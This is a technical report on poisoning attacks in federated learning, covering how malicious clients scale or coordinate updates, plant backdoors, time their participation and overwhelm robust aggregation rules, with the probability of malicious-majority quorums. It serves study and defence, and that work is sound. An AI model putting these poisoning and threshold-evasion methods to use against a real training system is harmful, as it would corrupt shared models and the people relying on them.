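# Maliciously controlled quorums in federated learning, and why adversarial training is a target

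## Background: federated learning, poisoned updates and adversarial training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, who train it on their own data and send back only the resulting change in the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but too private to collect. Google later trained keyboard models this way, Apple did the same for its keyboard and for speech recognition, and groups of hospitals and banks have built their own systems.

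The server cannot see the participants' data, so it has little basis for judging whether a contribution is honest. Researchers have designed combining rules that tolerate a limited number of dishonest participants. A quorum is the group whose contributions the server combines at one time. It is under malicious control when it has more dishonest members than the combining rule can tolerate.

### One round of training

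Training runs in rounds. The participants are called clients, and the server, in its role of combining what they send, is the aggregator. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template for a round that fits most systems:

1. The aggregator picks a set of clients from those that meet its conditions.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program.
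3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error on a small batch of examples.
4. The aggregator collects the clients' updates and combines them. It may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The aggregator applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

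The standard way of combining is a weighted average. In the form that Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, use, the new model is

$$w^{t+1} = w^{t} + \sum_{k \in S_t} \alpha_k \, \delta_k, \qquad \sum_{k \in S_t} \alpha_k = 1.$$

Here $w^t$ is the model's parameters at round $t$, $S_t$ is the quorum, and $\delta_k$ is client $k$'s update, meaning its locally trained parameters minus the ones it received. The weight $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s share of the training examples.

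Every client's update affects the average, and averaging puts no limit on the size of that effect. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter. The average is 1.0. If the third client sends 100 instead, the average rises to about 34. The third client can also choose a target for the average. If it knows or guesses that the other two updates add up to 1.9, it can send −16.9 to make the average exactly −5. A real model has millions of parameters, but the aggregator averages each one separately, so the same arithmetic applies to all of them.

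Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that takes a linear combination of the updates can tolerate even one client that sends whatever it likes. The literature calls such a client "Byzantine", and "malicious client" means the same thing here. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise notes that a single faulty machine can completely skew an average of gradients. The simplest remedy is to take the median instead. For example, the median of 0.9, 1.0 and 100 is 1.0. This protection lasts only while malicious clients are few enough.

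Bhagoji and colleagues tried the attack on a working system. One malicious client out of ten tried to make the shared model label a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Averaging would have shrunk its update to a tenth of its size, so the client multiplied the update by ten before sending it. After three rounds the shared model gave the wrong label with high confidence, and it still converged to good accuracy on ordinary validation pictures. An aggregator could easily have detected this crude version by testing each update separately, because the malicious update alone produced a much worse model than the others did, but standard federated averaging does not include that check.

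Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates and never a single one. This protects clients' privacy but makes updates harder to check. For example, the server cannot compute the median that some defences need from the sum alone. Avent and colleagues list the conflict between such protocols and defences against malicious clients among the field's open problems.

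### Who takes part

A phone keyboard may have hundreds of millions of users, but only a small fraction contribute to any one training round, partly because many phones are unavailable at any given time. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which asks a phone to train only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, so that the owner notices nothing. Phones meet those conditions mostly at night, and for a largely American population, the number taking part varied fourfold over the day. Between 6% and 10% of the chosen devices dropped out of a round, so the server typically invited 130% of the number it needed.

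Communication is the other constraint. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of one megabyte per second or less, so sending an update takes far longer than computing it. They therefore had each client do more training between transmissions, which cut the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy in a large next-word prediction task from 820 to 35. They also found that adding more clients to each round soon brings little further benefit. In one test, they split a set of handwritten digits among 100 clients so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. A small network needed 3,275 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one client per round, 664 with ten, 619 with twenty and 380 with all 100.

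So a server has little reason to call on every device, even if it could. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that tens of thousands of devices might check in during a given window, and the server would choose a few hundred of them. Later rounds were larger. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Japanese keyboard model with 6,500 devices per round. Over 3,000 rounds and 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed. Most of the rest never received any work from the server. Each quorum was less than one five-thousandth of the devices that were available over the whole run.

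Those figures describe Google's older system, which Daly and colleagues used as a baseline for its replacement. Google now trains these keyboard models on the server instead of in classic rounds. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and training runs inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that run only a program published in advance. This affects security as well as privacy, because a phone that never computes an update cannot send a false one, although it can presumably still upload false data. Federated learning in the original sense continues elsewhere.

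Organisations still use federated learning. Training across institutions is called "cross-silo" and training across phones "cross-device", and the two differ in almost every way that matters to an attacker. Avent and colleagues put the typical cross-silo system at 2 to 100 clients. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which three US nuclear security laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, train a shared language model through a central aggregation server while restricted data stays at each site. Members of a cross-silo system know one another, have signed agreements and usually take part in every round. One dishonest member would be a serious problem, but it would be a known organisation.

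Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking who their users were. They relied instead on Android's attestation mechanism to confirm that the device and the app were genuine, which they said gave "some protection" against compromised devices. The server also has only limited control over which devices it samples from a large and intermittently available population, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) explains. A single malicious phone may get one chance to contribute, or none, so the risk in this setting comes from someone who controls many phones.

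### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning attacks corrupt a machine learning model's training, while evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both end with the model giving wrong answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks in separate classes, according to the OECD's summary.

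A malicious client in federated learning can poison the model in two ways. It can falsify its data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train honestly on the result. Or it can write the update directly, as the client in the sandal experiment did. Direct manipulation is at least as powerful, because a malicious client can send any update that bad data would produce. Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no formal proof. Bhagoji and colleagues found that mislabelled data alone did not work in their setting, even when the attacker had about as many mislabelled examples as an ordinary client had real ones.

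Poisoners also differ in what they want. Some aim to ruin the model altogether, while others want a backdoor, a specific fault in a model that otherwise performs well. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. Anyone who later puts the mark on a picture of a green car can get the model to call it a bird. Backdoors are the form of poisoning most easily confused with evasion because the attacker also alters an input after training, but the mark works only because someone tampered with the training first.

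A pure evasion attack works on an honestly trained model. The attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. Federated learning makes this search easier because the aggregator sends the full model to every client it selects, so a malicious client can keep a copy and study it.

An attacker can also combine poisoning and evasion. Avent and colleagues raised the possibility of poisoning training to weaken a model's defences against evasion, and described research on it as still speculative. Adversarial training is the defence most exposed to this.

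### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. The limit needs a precise definition, and the usual choice for images is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For an original input $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the allowed inputs are

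$$\{\, x + \delta \;:\; \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a common value for $\varepsilon$ in small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which a person would hardly notice. For black-and-white handwritten digits, which are harder to disturb, experimenters often allow 0.3. The allowed inputs fill a box centred on $x$, although the literature calls it a ball.

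Trying every point in the box is out of the question, so attackers follow the gradient. Training computes how the model's error, or loss, would change with each parameter; an attacker computes how it would change with each pixel. The simplest attack moves all pixels once, by the full budget, in the directions that raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start at a random point in the box around $x$.
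2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left the box, put it back on the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\Pi$ is the return to the box. (The procedure climbs the loss. The name survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) An attacker can run it again from other random points and keep the worst result.

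Adversarial training turns this attack into a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

For each example, the inner maximum is the model's loss under the most harmful change $\delta$ in the set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$. The goal is to choose the parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs that PGD produces. With this method, Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

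Adversarial training relies heavily on PGD as a substitute for the true maximum of the loss. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD does not find. A failed PGD attack is therefore only evidence, not proof, that a model has no weakness.

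In a federated system the clients do this work. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, took what they believed were the first steps in combining the two methods. Each client runs PGD on part of every batch of its own data, leaves the remainder clean, and computes the gradient

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{adv}}, y^{(i)}\big) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big),$$

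where $K$ of the $N$ examples in the batch are adversarial. In their basic experiments $K$ was half of $N$. The client then sends its weights or gradients to the aggregator, which averages them as it would any others. The burden on clients is considerable: with the 40 PGD steps that Zizzo and colleagues used for handwritten digits, each adversarial example costs 40 gradient computations before any learning takes place.

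In the scenario in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), the aggregator instructs its clients to use adversarial training to make the model robust. It can do little more than instruct them, because the adversarial examples never leave the client, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) points out that even verifying clients' work can be difficult. Each client sends the aggregator a list of numbers, and a client that ran no PGD at all can send a list of the same length.

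## What it means for a quorum to be under malicious control

Every robust rule for combining clients' updates needs enough honest clients in the round, but how many it needs depends on the rule. For example, one rule may tolerate two malicious clients out of five while another does not.

### Senses of "quorum"

In a parliament or a club, a quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present before the meeting can do business. Similarly, a quorum in a distributed database is the minimum number of votes an operation needs before the system carries it out. This keeps copies of the data consistent, even when parts of the system lose contact with each other.

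IBM's federated learning software has a setting called Quorum. IBM's *Hyperparameter definitions* describes it as the share of registered participants that must respond before training goes ahead. It ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1, which requires everyone to respond. If too few participants respond before a time limit, the experiment ends.

In research on controlled quorums, "quorum" means the group of clients in a round, not a minimum number of clients. Zizzo and colleagues use the word this way in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*. Two of them, Rawat and Sinn, also co-wrote the white paper on IBM's software, *IBM Federated Learning* (Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2020), but that does not show that they took the word from the software's quorum setting.

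Requiring a minimum number of responses does not prevent malicious control, and a low minimum can make control easier. Suppose that ten participants have registered, three of them are malicious, and the minimum is set to 0.5, so half must reply. If the aggregator combines the first five replies and the malicious participants answer fastest, they supply three of the five, a majority.

### Aggregation rules and their thresholds

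Let *n* be the number of clients in the quorum and *k* the number of malicious ones. An aggregation rule's tolerance threshold, *f*, is the largest number of malicious clients for which its guarantee holds. Attackers control the quorum when *k* is greater than *f*. Plain averaging has a threshold of zero.

Many rules let the operator set *f*, within limits. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) write in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that malicious clients "can control the output of the aggregation" once a round contains more than *f* of them. They also mention the extreme case of a server that samples one client per round. If that client is malicious, it has full control whatever the rule.

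The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that clients send for each parameter and takes the middle one. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, and two malicious clients both send 9. The malicious values raise the median from 1.0 to 1.1, and sending 9,000 instead would not raise it any further. But if three of the five clients are malicious and all send the same value, the median is that value, whether it is 9 or 9,000.

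As long as malicious clients are a minority, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values. Once they are a majority, they can all send the same number and make it the median. The median therefore tolerates up to ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 malicious clients out of *n*. Zizzo and colleagues cite *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) for this condition.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) describes a server that discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the remaining *n* − 2*f*. With the earlier values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 9 and 9, if *f* is 2, only the middle value, 1.1, survives, so the two attackers don't control the quorum. They do if *f* is 1, because the server then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 9 to get 3.7, and they can push that average as high as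 they like.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and picks one of them. It relies on honest updates being close together:

1. For each update, find the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. This is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

Krum's guarantee requires *n* > 2*k* + 2, so a bare honest majority is not enough, as the same five values show. With *f* set to 2, each score counts only the nearest neighbour. The two attackers are at distance zero from each other, so both score zero, the best possible score, and Krum outputs 9. With *f* set to 1, each score counts two neighbours. The attackers' second neighbour is an honest value 7.9 away, so Krum outputs 1.0.

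MultiKrum averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores instead of taking only the best one. Practitioners have long preferred it, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove that it is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Krum is weak in large models because an update can be close to its neighbours overall and still contain a harmful change in a few of its millions of parameters. Bulyan addresses this by adding a second stage. In the version that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes, the server uses Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* − 2 updates, takes their coordinate-wise median, and averages the *n* − 4*f* − 2 selected updates closest to it. Both stages discard updates, so Bulyan needs *n* ≥ 4*k* + 3. In a quorum of 51 with *f* set to 12, the first stage leaves 25 updates and the second leaves one.

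| Rule | Condition | Tolerated when *n* = 5 | Tolerated when *n* = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | *k* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | *k* ≤ ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean, largest setting | *n* > 2*k* | 2 | 25 |
| Krum | *n* > 2*k* + 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Bulyan | *n* ≥ 4*k* + 3 | 0 | 12 |

A more elaborate aggregation rule can be easier to overwhelm. In a quorum of five, Bulyan's guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious client, while the median tolerates two. Zizzo and colleagues used the median with five clients per round in their experiments, so their attacker needed to control three.

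### A formal definition of robustness

These conditions give the number of malicious clients a rule can withstand, but not how well it withstands them. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put both into one definition. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\big\| F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \big\| x_i - \bar{x}_S \big\|^2,$$

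where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The group $S$ stands for the honest clients. The server does not know who they are, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. The left side is the squared error of the result. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, so a smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule.

In the median example with two attackers, the honest average is 1.0 and the variance is about 0.0067. The result, 1.1, has a squared error of 0.01, which is 1.5 times the variance. With three attackers, every group of three includes at least one attacker, so the inequality no longer protects the two honest clients.

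Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ that works in all cases. They prove that it can be finite only if $n > 2f$, and that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. For a quorum of 51, this lower limit rises from 0.12 when the rule must tolerate 5 malicious clients to 0.44 for 12 clients, 8 for 24 clients and 25 for 25 clients. Even the best possible rule therefore gets much worse as the malicious share approaches one half.

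Actual aggregation rules do not always reach the limit, which is 0.125 for 100 clients with 10 malicious. Bounds from Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's coefficient between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates.

The coefficient matters because it carries over from one round to the whole of training. Allouah and colleagues showed in *Fixing by Mixing* that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent with an $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule, the model $\hat{\theta}$ satisfies

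$$\big\| \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat{\theta}) \big\|^2 \;\le\; 4 \kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}{T}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $L$ limits how sharply the gradients can change. The left side would be zero at a point where the honest clients' loss is flat. The second term on the right shrinks as training goes on, but the first term remains. It is proportional to $\kappa$ and to $G^2$, which measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another. The theorem assumes at most $f$ malicious clients in every round, an assumption that a single controlled quorum breaks.

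### Why no rule can pass one half

A rule that works only from the current updates cannot have a threshold of half the quorum or more, however well it is engineered. The proof swaps the honest and malicious clients. Liu and colleagues prove it with two clients, and *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses two equal groups at −1 and +1.

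Suppose a server receives −1 from clients 1 to 3 and +1 from clients 4 to 6. If clients 1 to 3 are honest and the rest are malicious, the right answer is −1. If the roles are swapped, the right answer is +1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so a fixed rule gives the same output, which must be at least 1 away from the right answer in one of them. If the clients send plus or minus a million instead, the error is at least a million.

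Randomizing the rule does not help, because a rule that gives a negative output with probability 0.7 does so in both worlds, and in the second world it therefore has the wrong sign at least 70% of the time.

A malicious majority is no easier to deal with. Suppose two honest clients send −1 and three malicious ones send +1. A server that must allow for up to three malicious clients can't rule out that the three sending +1 are honest and the other two are malicious. A rule that follows the larger group, such as the median, outputs the attackers' value of +1.

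The argument assumes that the server has no trusted data. If it had even a few genuine examples, it could try both candidate updates and see which one improves the model. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, developed this idea for data of which only a minority is genuine. Their algorithms return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, and one can then use a small verified dataset to choose from the list. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The chosen answer may still be imprecise. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough lists, so the answers chosen from them were rough too.

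It also assumes that the server has no memory of earlier rounds. Memory helps only if those rounds contained useful evidence. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the malicious client always behaves like an honest client with different data, so the server could not tell which of the two clients to believe even with a longer record of both. But in federated learning the quorum changes from round to round, and a server may be able to compare a suspicious update with the results of earlier quorums in which most clients were honest.

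The last assumption is that the server has no information about the clients' identities. This fits a network of anonymous phones, but not a hospital network that has audited three of its six members and so has a reason to prefer updates from those three.

Knowing the range of honest updates would also help. With a known maximum of 1.2, the server could reject an update of one million, but it still could not choose between −1 and +1.

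### What the attacker knows and can do

Zizzo and colleagues assume that malicious clients cannot determine when the server selects them, but can coordinate their updates when several are in the same round. The malicious clients share all the data they hold, and they know the aggregation rule and the updates that the honest clients are sending.

Attackers can still wait, despite the limit on timing. In the experiments, the malicious clients did not attack until the model was almost fully trained and at least three of them were in the same quorum of five. Zizzo and colleagues assume that random selection prevents attackers from coordinating over several rounds to degrade the model gradually. That assumption may be too optimistic. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, consider attackers who take part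 mainly in rounds with few participants, which raises their share of the quorum.

Assuming that the attacker knows the honest updates favors the attacker, since clients do not normally see what others send. This knowledge helps an attacker hit an exact target when the server averages updates, but it matters much less when the server takes the median. If three of five clients send identical updates, they determine the median of every parameter, whatever the other two send.

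Some researchers have considered it unrealistic for attackers to write their own updates in deployed systems, and have preferred to study attackers who can only falsify their data. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that this distinction can matter less. In their setting, whenever an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with false updates that converge, it can also bring the model as close to that target as it likes with false data alone. Their theorem covers personalised federated learning, in which each client also keeps its own version of the model. It requires convex losses, so it does not settle the question for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

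### Hard cases

The number of malicious clients in a quorum can exceed the threshold without harming the model. The simplest case is a malicious majority that behaves honestly while it waits for a better time to attack. Attackers can also fail because they coordinate badly. If two honest clients send 1.0 and 1.1 and three attackers send −9, 5 and 9, the median is still 1.1 because the attackers pulled in opposite directions. Maric and Abbas also distinguish between a broken guarantee and a damaged model, and note that whether damage follows depends on the aggregation rule, the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model.

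The published threshold may also be lower than the number of clients that attackers need. In the Krum example with *f* set to 1, two attackers exceeded the threshold, yet Krum still picked an honest value. By moving closer to the honest clients, they could have made it output about 1.24, but nothing further from the honest values. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Krum, mainly by counting one more neighbour in each score, and proves that the new version tolerates any malicious minority. A quorum of 51 with 25 malicious clients is therefore controlled under the original rule but within tolerance under the modified one. For rules like Krum, "controlled" is best read as meaning that the guarantee no longer holds, so the attackers might determine the result.

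Attackers below the threshold still have some influence. Suppose three honest clients send 0, 1 and 1, and two malicious clients send −1. The server cannot tell whether the honest group is {0, 1, 1}, with an average of 2/3, or {0, −1, −1}, with an average of −2/3. Any output is at least 2/3 away from one of these averages, so the squared error for that group is at least 4/9. This is twice the honest variance of 2/9, and a ratio of 2 is the lower limit $f/(n-2f)$ for two malicious clients out of five. The attack relies on disagreement among the honest clients. If all three had sent the same value, the median would have returned it because they are a majority.

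An error of this size can reverse the direction of learning. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median, −0.1, is an honest client's value and well within the guarantee, but it moves the parameter the wrong way. Under some conditions, attackers below Krum's threshold can even get Krum to select one of their updates.

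## How often a quorum is controlled, by chance and by choice

When a server picks its clients at random, the number of malicious clients in the quorum varies from round to round, so attackers who hold a small minority of all clients will occasionally hold a majority in a single round. How often this happens depends on the attackers' share of the population, the size of the quorum and the length of training. Attackers can also improve their odds by influencing when they take part or by creating fake clients.

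### The chance in a single round

Suppose there are $N$ clients, $M$ of them malicious, and the server draws a quorum of $n$ different clients, with every possible quorum equally likely. To count the quorums with exactly $k$ malicious members, multiply the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $M$ malicious clients by the number of ways to fill the other $n-k$ places with honest ones. Dividing by the total number of quorums gives the hypergeometric distribution:

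$$\Pr(k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The chance of a controlled quorum, $P$, is the sum of this expression over every $k$ above the tolerance threshold $f$.

In the 2021 experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, 175 of the 500 clients were malicious, and the attackers needed three of the five places in a quorum to control it. About 255.2 billion different quorums of five can be drawn from 500 clients. Of these, 46.2 billion contain exactly three malicious clients, 12.3 billion contain four and 1.3 billion contain five. Together these are 23.4% of the total, so the attackers control nearly one round in four.

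At these odds, the attackers hardly need to choose when to take part. They wait 4.3 rounds on average for a quorum they control, and the chance of controlling none in 18 rounds is below 1%.

If the population is much larger than the quorum, drawing one client barely changes the mix of those that remain. One can then treat each place in the quorum as a separate draw that is malicious with probability $q = M/N$, which gives the simpler binomial approximation:

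$$P \approx \sum_{k=f+1}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

For the 2021 experiments this gives 23.5%, almost the same as the exact answer.

None of this applies when every client takes part in every round, as in most cross-silo systems. Attackers then control either every quorum or none.

### Over a whole training run

An attacker who needs only one controlled round has as many chances as there are rounds. If the rounds are independent, the chance of escaping a controlled quorum $W$ times in a row is $(1-P)^W$, so the chance of meeting at least one is

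$$1 - (1-P)^W.$$

The table applies this to a run of 2,500 rounds with five clients per round and median aggregation. The figures for 35% use the exact distribution for 500 clients, and the others use the binomial approximation.

| Malicious share of all clients | Chance of control per round | Expected controlled rounds in 2,500 | Chance of at least one in 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 23.4% | 586 | practically certain |
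| 10% | 0.86% | 21 | practically certain |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.000001% | 0.000025 | 0.0025% |

Control requires three malicious clients at once, so its probability is roughly proportional to $q^3$ when the share of malicious clients, $q$, is small. Ten times fewer attackers therefore means about a thousand times fewer controlled rounds. Zizzo and colleagues wrote that even a small proportion of adversaries is likely to break the thresholds in some round, given enough rounds. That is right for a 10% share, but at 1% the average wait is about 100,000 rounds, far longer than any training run this report has described so far.

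The probability of at least one round with a malicious majority rises towards 1 as training continues, with each further round adding less than the one before. With 10% malicious clients and five clients per round, it is 8% after 10 rounds, 58% after 100 and 82% after 200. The chance of avoiding every such round falls exponentially, halving about every 81 rounds in this example. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) states instead that the probability of at least one such round "grows exponentially with iterations". This is incorrect because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the error does not affect the paper's proposed method, which is meant to survive such rounds.

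Real rounds are not quite independent. For example, a phone that has just taken part may have to wait before its next turn. The expected number of controlled rounds is still $W \times P$ if every client is equally likely to appear in each round, because expected values add even when events are not independent. The chance of at least one controlled round is therefore at most $W \times P$.

### How large a quorum needs to be

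A larger quorum resembles the client population more closely. When 35% of clients are malicious, going from five clients per round to 51 cuts the attackers' chance of defeating the median from 23.4% to about 1.4%. That is still too high, because attackers would control about 34 of 2,500 rounds. When 10% of clients are malicious, a quorum of 51 has a malicious majority about twice in ten trillion rounds.

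These figures depend on the aggregation rule. If 10% of clients are malicious, a quorum of 51 contains more than 12 malicious clients, the most Bulyan can tolerate, in about 0.12% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 2,500 is about 95%. The plain median filters less than Bulyan, but its guarantee would hold almost indefinitely at the same malicious fraction.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues work out how large a quorum has to be. Their condition relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two proportions $a$ and $q$ it is

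$$D(a, q) = a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the malicious share of the population and $a$ is the malicious share of a quorum. The divergence $D(a,q)$ is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. For any $a$ above $q$, the chance of drawing a quorum of $n$ clients whose malicious share is $a$ or more is at most $e^{-nD(a,q)}$. Each client added to the quorum therefore multiplies this bound by the same factor, which is smaller when $a$ is further from $q$.

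The condition follows in two steps. Over $W$ rounds, the chance of at least one bad quorum is at most $W e^{-nD}$. To keep it below some accepted failure probability $\delta$, the server needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(W/\delta)}{D(f/n,\, q)}.$$

This is awkward to use because $n$ appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues therefore give a direct formula for a quorum size at which some suitable threshold $f$, below half the quorum, is sure to exist:

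$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4W/\delta)}{D(1/2,\, q)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

They report 26 clients for 10% malicious, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, and the figure checks out. The divergence $D(1/2, 0.1)$ is about 0.511 and $\ln(4 \times 500/0.01)$ is about 12.21. Their ratio is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Malicious share | $D(1/2, q)$ | Quorum size for 500 rounds at 99% confidence |
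|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.614 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.511 | 26 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 57 |
| 35% | 0.047 | 261 |
| 45% | 0.005 | 2,431 |

For the 35% of clients that were malicious in the 2021 experiments, the formula gives 261 clients per round instead of five, more than half of the 500 available. Longer training raises the requirement much less than more attackers do, because the number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm. Training ten times as long adds four or five clients per round when 10% are malicious and about 49 when 35% are.

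The formula gives a quorum size that is sufficient but larger than necessary. For the median and a large population with 10% malicious clients, adding up the binomial terms directly shows that 17 clients already meet the same standard. But Allouah and colleagues prove that if the quorum is smaller than the formula's size by more than a constant factor, the chance of a bad round exceeds the accepted level, whatever threshold the server sets.

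They also looked for the minimum sample size in practice by training an image classifier on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, about half the guaranteed minimum of 57 that the formula gives for that share of attackers. The observed limit presumably varies with the attack and the aggregation rule, which here was a trimmed mean applied after averaging each update with its nearest neighbours.

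Making the quorum larger than the minimum also reduces the error that malicious clients cause in rounds they do not control, because the server can set a lower threshold relative to the size of the quorum. With 20% of clients malicious and the same 500 rounds, this benefit levels off at 186 clients, according to a second formula in the paper. Above that size, the error limit is already of the best possible order.

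### Attackers who choose their rounds

All these calculations assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas drop this assumption and study networks with unreliable connections, such as satellite networks, where the number of clients in a round can vary widely.

Rounds with few clients are riskier even by chance alone, because the malicious share of a quorum varies more when the quorum is small. Its variance is about $q(1-q)/k$, where $k$ is the number of clients in the quorum and $q$ is the malicious share of all clients. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, with a rule that fails when a third of the quorum is malicious. When each client had a 2% chance of taking part, so that a typical round had four clients, attackers reached that one-third limit in more than 21% of rounds.

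However, the risk moves up and down as the quorum shrinks, because clients come in whole numbers. In the same setting, a round of four clients reaches the limit only if at least two are malicious, which happens 11% of the time. A round of three needs only one malicious client, and the chance rises to 39%. For a round of one, it falls to 15%.

Attackers who can influence their own participation do better. If malicious clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, the expected malicious share among participants is approximately

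$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (N-M)\, p_H}.$$

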